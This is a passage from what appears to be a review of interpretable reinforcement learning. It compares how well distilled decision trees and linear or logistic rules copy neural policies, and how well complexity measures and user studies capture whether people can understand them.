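| Task and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
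| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

(The A2C networks for the two Atari games always took the same action, so copying them was trivial.)

Copies that matched the network's actions more often did not always earn more reward. For the DQN network in LunarLander, the tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states and the logistic regression did so in 73%, but the logistic regression earned over four times as much reward as the tree. It also earned almost twice as much as the network, which suggests that the network was not very good at landing.

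Qian and colleagues report scores for the full trees but print only the first three levels, so readers see a simpler policy than the one tested. They also asked 50 people to predict the tree's action in four Ms. Pac-Man states. The published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the printed tree begins with feature 13 and a threshold of 0.81, so it is unclear how the answers relate to that tree.

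### Two linear rules

The linear regressions show most clearly why the inputs need names. For the PPO network in LunarLander, the rule is

f = 1.81 − 0.025x − 0.575y − 0.676vₓ − 2.69v_y + 1.12θ + 4.57ω − 0.536c_L − 1.12c_R.

The inputs are the spacecraft's position (x and y), its horizontal and vertical speed, its angle θ, its angular speed ω, and whether its left and right legs touch the ground. The policy rounds f to the nearest action number: 0 for no engine, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine.

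In one of the paper's examples, the spacecraft is falling at 0.17 (v_y = −0.17). The rule gives f = 2.02 and fires the main engine, which slows the fall. If the spacecraft fell at 0.6 with everything else unchanged, f would be about 3.18, and the policy would fire the right engine. A reader can see that this makes no sense, because a faster fall calls for the main engine even more.

The mistake comes from treating action numbers as quantities. If the network fires the left engine (action 1) in half of a group of similar states and the right engine (action 3) in the other half, the regression predicts the average, 2, which is the main engine. Logistic regression avoids this by computing a separate score for each action.

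The rule for the PPO network in RoadRunner has the same form:

f = 10.88 − 0.508x₁ + 0.638x₂ + 0.346x₃ + … + 0.415x₁₆.

In the paper's example, f is 8.52, so the agent takes action 9. If x₉ were 5 units higher, f would be about 6.17 and the agent would take action 6. A person can do this calculation as easily as the one for LunarLander, but can't judge whether the change in action is sensible, because nobody knows what x₉ measures. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning and hope to use vision-language models to find features that do.

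Both linear rules fail as policies, but the same contrast applies to the logistic regressions that succeed. The LunarLander regression kept 99.1% of the PPO network's return with at most 36 numbers, nine for each of the four actions, and all its inputs are physical quantities. The RoadRunner regression did even better relative to its network, but it needs up to 306 numbers, and all its inputs are unnamed.

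## Measuring whether fewer or clearer inputs help people understand a policy

A logistic regression with 36 numbers isn't necessarily easier to understand than one with 306. Researchers mostly rely on such counts because studies with people are expensive. Saulières lists 88 works that build interpretable policies, of which 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 copy an opaque one. Studies in which people try to read such a policy seem to be much rarer.

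### Counts and timings in place of readers

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | How many quantities a reader has to know | What they mean and how the rule combines them |
| Formula length | How much there is to read | How hard each step is to understand |
| Tree size | How much there is to read | That one decision follows only one path |
| Time to compute an action | The work of following one decision | The rest of the policy |
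| Time to verify a property | How easily software can prove something about the policy | Whether a person could see it |

Measuring clarity by formula length, as Maes and colleagues do, or by tree size assumes that shorter policies are clearer. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), for example, cuts branches from distilled trees and calls the smaller trees "quantitatively interpretable". But length can mislead, since few readers would understand Maes and colleagues' six-symbol formula for the car on the hill.

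Verification time is an even less direct measure of whether people can read a policy. Suppose an engineer wants proof that a car never accelerates at more than 5 m/s² when a person is within 5 metres. A decision tree divides the possible states into boxes, one for each leaf, so a program can find the boxes that contain such states and check the output in each. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) argues that for trees this work grows only in proportion to the number of questions times the number of state variables. A computer could therefore quite easily check a tree with 100,000 questions, which is far too many for a person to read.

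### Comparing 40,000 policies without people

In 2024, Kohler and colleagues complained that researchers had no tools for comparing policies of different kinds, such as a tree and a program. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, proposed a method with two measures. The time a computer takes to choose one action stands in for the effort of following a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading the whole policy.

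They first "unfold" every policy by writing it out as plain Python, one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same type scored almost the same however many parameters they had, presumably because library code hides most of the computation. They criticise Luo and colleagues for comparing the speed of neural networks and logical rules without first writing both in a common language.

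One of their unfolded policies is for the mountain car. It computes three scores from the position p and the speed v, and takes the action with the highest score:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.83v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Compare this with an imaginary decision tree for the same task that has 127 questions in seven levels:

| | Linear policy | Tree |
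|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2 | 2 |
| Operations for one action | 14 | 7 |
| Numbers in the whole policy | 9 | 127 thresholds |

The tree takes less time to choose an action, the linear policy is smaller, and both use the same number of inputs. None of these measures of simplicity reflects what a reader might notice about the linear policy. Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, it pushes right when v is 0.05 and left when v is −0.05. The one-symbol rule that Hein and colleagues evolved does the same there, because it always pushes in the direction of motion.

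Kohler and colleagues took neural networks that other researchers had trained and distilled each one into linear policies, ordinary decision trees, trees that split on weighted sums of variables, and very small neural networks. They did this in 16 environments: eight control tasks, four simulated robots, and four Atari games whose inputs were lists of objects instead of pixels. They produced about 40,000 policies, only about 400 of them for the Atari games, and then ran the best policy of each type for 100 new episodes.

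No type of policy was best on every task. By both measures, the best balance of return and simplicity came from a small neural network on LunarLander and a tree on Pong.

Kohler and colleagues defend their measures partly by comparing the results with earlier findings. Trees rate as more interpretable than neural networks when judged by computing time, which agrees with several user studies, mostly of classification models. Size can put neural networks ahead, which fits Lipton's argument that a compact network may be easier to read than a very deep tree. This agreement is weak support, because when two measures can rank the same policies in opposite orders, one of them will match almost any preference people express. Both measures also tracked verification time, but Kohler and colleagues tested that only on neural networks.

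### State dimension and readable policies

Relatively simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 state variables, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17. None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, which has 180. Kohler and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict their two measures, computing time and size, from seven attributes of each environment. The number of state variables was the most important attribute for both, with 81% of the total importance for computing time and 36% for size.

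This is a strong association, but part of it follows directly from the number of weights in the policy. A linear policy has one weight for every combination of input and action, plus a constant for each action. That makes 126 numbers for Pong, which has six actions, and 3,258 for Seaquest, which has 18. The larger policy takes longer to compute even if most of its weights hardly matter. The environments also differ in many ways, and 16 environments are too few to separate the effects of seven attributes with much confidence.

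The correlation also doesn't show that removing variables within one task makes its policy easier to read. Removing variables can make the policy worse, as happened with most of Delfosse and colleagues' decision trees when the relations between objects were removed. Kohler and colleagues say they did not evaluate sparsity in linear policies and neural networks, which would have been the closest thing in their study to variable selection.

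*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* varies the number of variables within a task. Its policies are small trees with a linear formula in each leaf, and the researchers limited how many state variables each formula could use. In the traffic task, a car on a figure-of-eight road has to keep the vehicles around it moving smoothly.

| Variables per formula | LunarLander: parameters | LunarLander: return | Traffic: parameters | Traffic: return |
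|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 190 | 93 | 1,072 |
| 2 | 101 | 258 | 125 | 1,089 |
| 3 | 133 | 276 | 157 | 1,049 |
| All | 165 | 301 | 509 | 994 |

On LunarLander, tighter limits clearly reduced the return. In the traffic task, formulas with one or two variables did at least as well as formulas with all of them.

The researchers also tried leaves with a fixed output instead of a formula. On LunarLander, a tree with these leaves scored 192, about the same as the tree with one variable per formula, but it had 32 leaves instead of eight and 157 parameters instead of 69. Removing variables from one part of a policy can therefore make the rest larger. The limit on variables also applies to each leaf separately, so the whole policy may still use every variable.

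### People and apartment prices

Direct evidence on whether fewer inputs help people comes from supervised prediction, where each case has one correct answer and no policy is involved. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people online and asked them to estimate apartment prices, in most cases with the help of a linear model.

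One version of the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature versions were about equally accurate and made the same rounded prediction for all but one of the test apartments. The two-feature version is therefore a good example of successful variable selection, since it loses almost nothing by ignoring six features.

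In the first two experiments, participants also guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model did this best. Those who saw the coefficients of the eight-feature model did worst, even worse than those who saw no coefficients. Combining few inputs with a visible rule helped, but a visible rule with many inputs seems to have confused people.

To test whether people would catch mistakes, the researchers included unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overestimated that apartment's price. The researchers measured how far people's estimates differed from the model's.

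| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the coefficients on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | Only the two-feature model; half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no clear effect with it |

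Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the model's coefficients distracted people from the apartment. The number of features did not strongly affect how well people caught the model's mistakes. On ordinary apartments, where following the model would have helped, people followed the two-feature model with visible coefficients no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden ones.

So people can get better at predicting a model without getting better at noticing when it is wrong. This may not carry over to policies, because a bad action may cause trouble only many steps later and participants would have no list of correct actions to learn from. By contrast, the readable tree of Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agent did expose a mistake, but the people estimating prices were not experts and had a different task.

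Everyone in the experiments saw all eight features of each apartment, even when the model used only two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this may have led some people to consider the two-feature model too simple. Doctors would be in the same position with SEEK's sepsis policy, since they know far more about a patient than the three measurements it uses.

### People who try to follow a policy

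The studies of reinforcement learning policies are much smaller. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people received three policies for the cart-pole task: a decision tree, a list of if-then rules and a simplified neural network. For each policy, they had to work out the action it would take in five states. They rated the tree and the list as more interpretable and usable than the network, and finished faster with them. The researchers did not compare the number of correct answers.

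People's ratings of a model can be a poor guide to how they use it. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but did not rely on it more.

The cart-pole study also did not test the effect of having fewer inputs. The researchers had simplified their trees by keeping only the variable with the largest weight in each question, but no group worked with the original trees. The simplification lowered the return from 500 to 499.5 on the cart-pole and from 98 to −88 on LunarLander.

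A prediction test can compare people's answers before and after they see an explanation. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) uses this kind of test to evaluate tree and text explanations. Participants predict four actions before the explanation and four after it, and rate their confidence in each answer from 0.2 to 1. The score for each set of four adds the confidence ratings for correct answers and subtracts those for wrong ones. The result is the second score minus the first.

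Someone who gets all four right both times, with a confidence of 0.6 before and 1 after, would score 4 − 2.4 = 1.6. This positive score reflects only the person's higher confidence. The researchers therefore also counted the correct answers in the second round, which is easier to interpret.

Prediction tests also need a suitable baseline. In *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), people saw logical rules extracted from a driving agent's network, along with the agent's view of the road, then chose which of two steering angles the agent would use. They were right more than half the time, which the researchers take as evidence that the rules are useful. But people who drive could probably do better than chance from the view of the road alone. The researchers call the experiment minimal and ask for more rigorous studies.

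*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) gave participants written explanations of two agents in a simulated search and rescue mission. Participants judged whether each explanation was reasonable and helpful, and predicted the agent's next move according to the explanation. This tests whether the text is clear and convincing, but doesn't change the policy's inputs.

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man from compressed inputs, and asked them to predict its action in four states. These inputs are unnamed features of the screen, as in ReShap. On one path, the tree outputs action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 is at most 2,305 and feature 2 is at most 6,695.

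This tree also fits the questions from the 2026 study by Qian and colleagues, which don't match the tree printed in their paper. In the second question, features 12, 4 and 2 are about 6,893, 765 and 6,188, which leads to action 7. The participants therefore probably read the older tree, which Qian and Zhao had fitted to only 36 states, rather than the one scored in the 2026 paper. That paper presents the answers and response times only as charts.

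In both studies, people could answer correctly just by comparing numbers, even if they had never seen the game. The task tests whether they can follow the rule. Researchers could test understanding by asking whether an action makes sense, or what the agent would do if a ghost came closer. Participants could hardly answer either question without names for the features.

### Which of the three techniques people have tested

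The apartment experiments are the closest test of variable selection, but they concern a prediction model rather than a policy. None of these studies compares how well people understand a policy before and after variable selection.

The two Ms. Pac-Man studies used inputs compressed by dimensionality reduction, but every participant received the same kind of input, so the results can't show whether compression helped or hindered them. No study appears to have tested feature discovery with people. In work on named concepts, Ye and colleagues and Raman and colleagues tested corrections, but simulated the people who made them.

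The design of the apartment experiments would suit policies well because everyone sees the same outputs and only the presentation changes. Researchers could write one policy for the car on the hill in four ways: with position and speed, with those two plus ten irrelevant variables, with those two plus the car's energy, and with only two unnamed mixtures of position and speed. All four would choose the same action in every situation. Participants could predict what the car will do from a new starting point, then look for a planted fault, such as a part of the valley where the car never reverses when it should.
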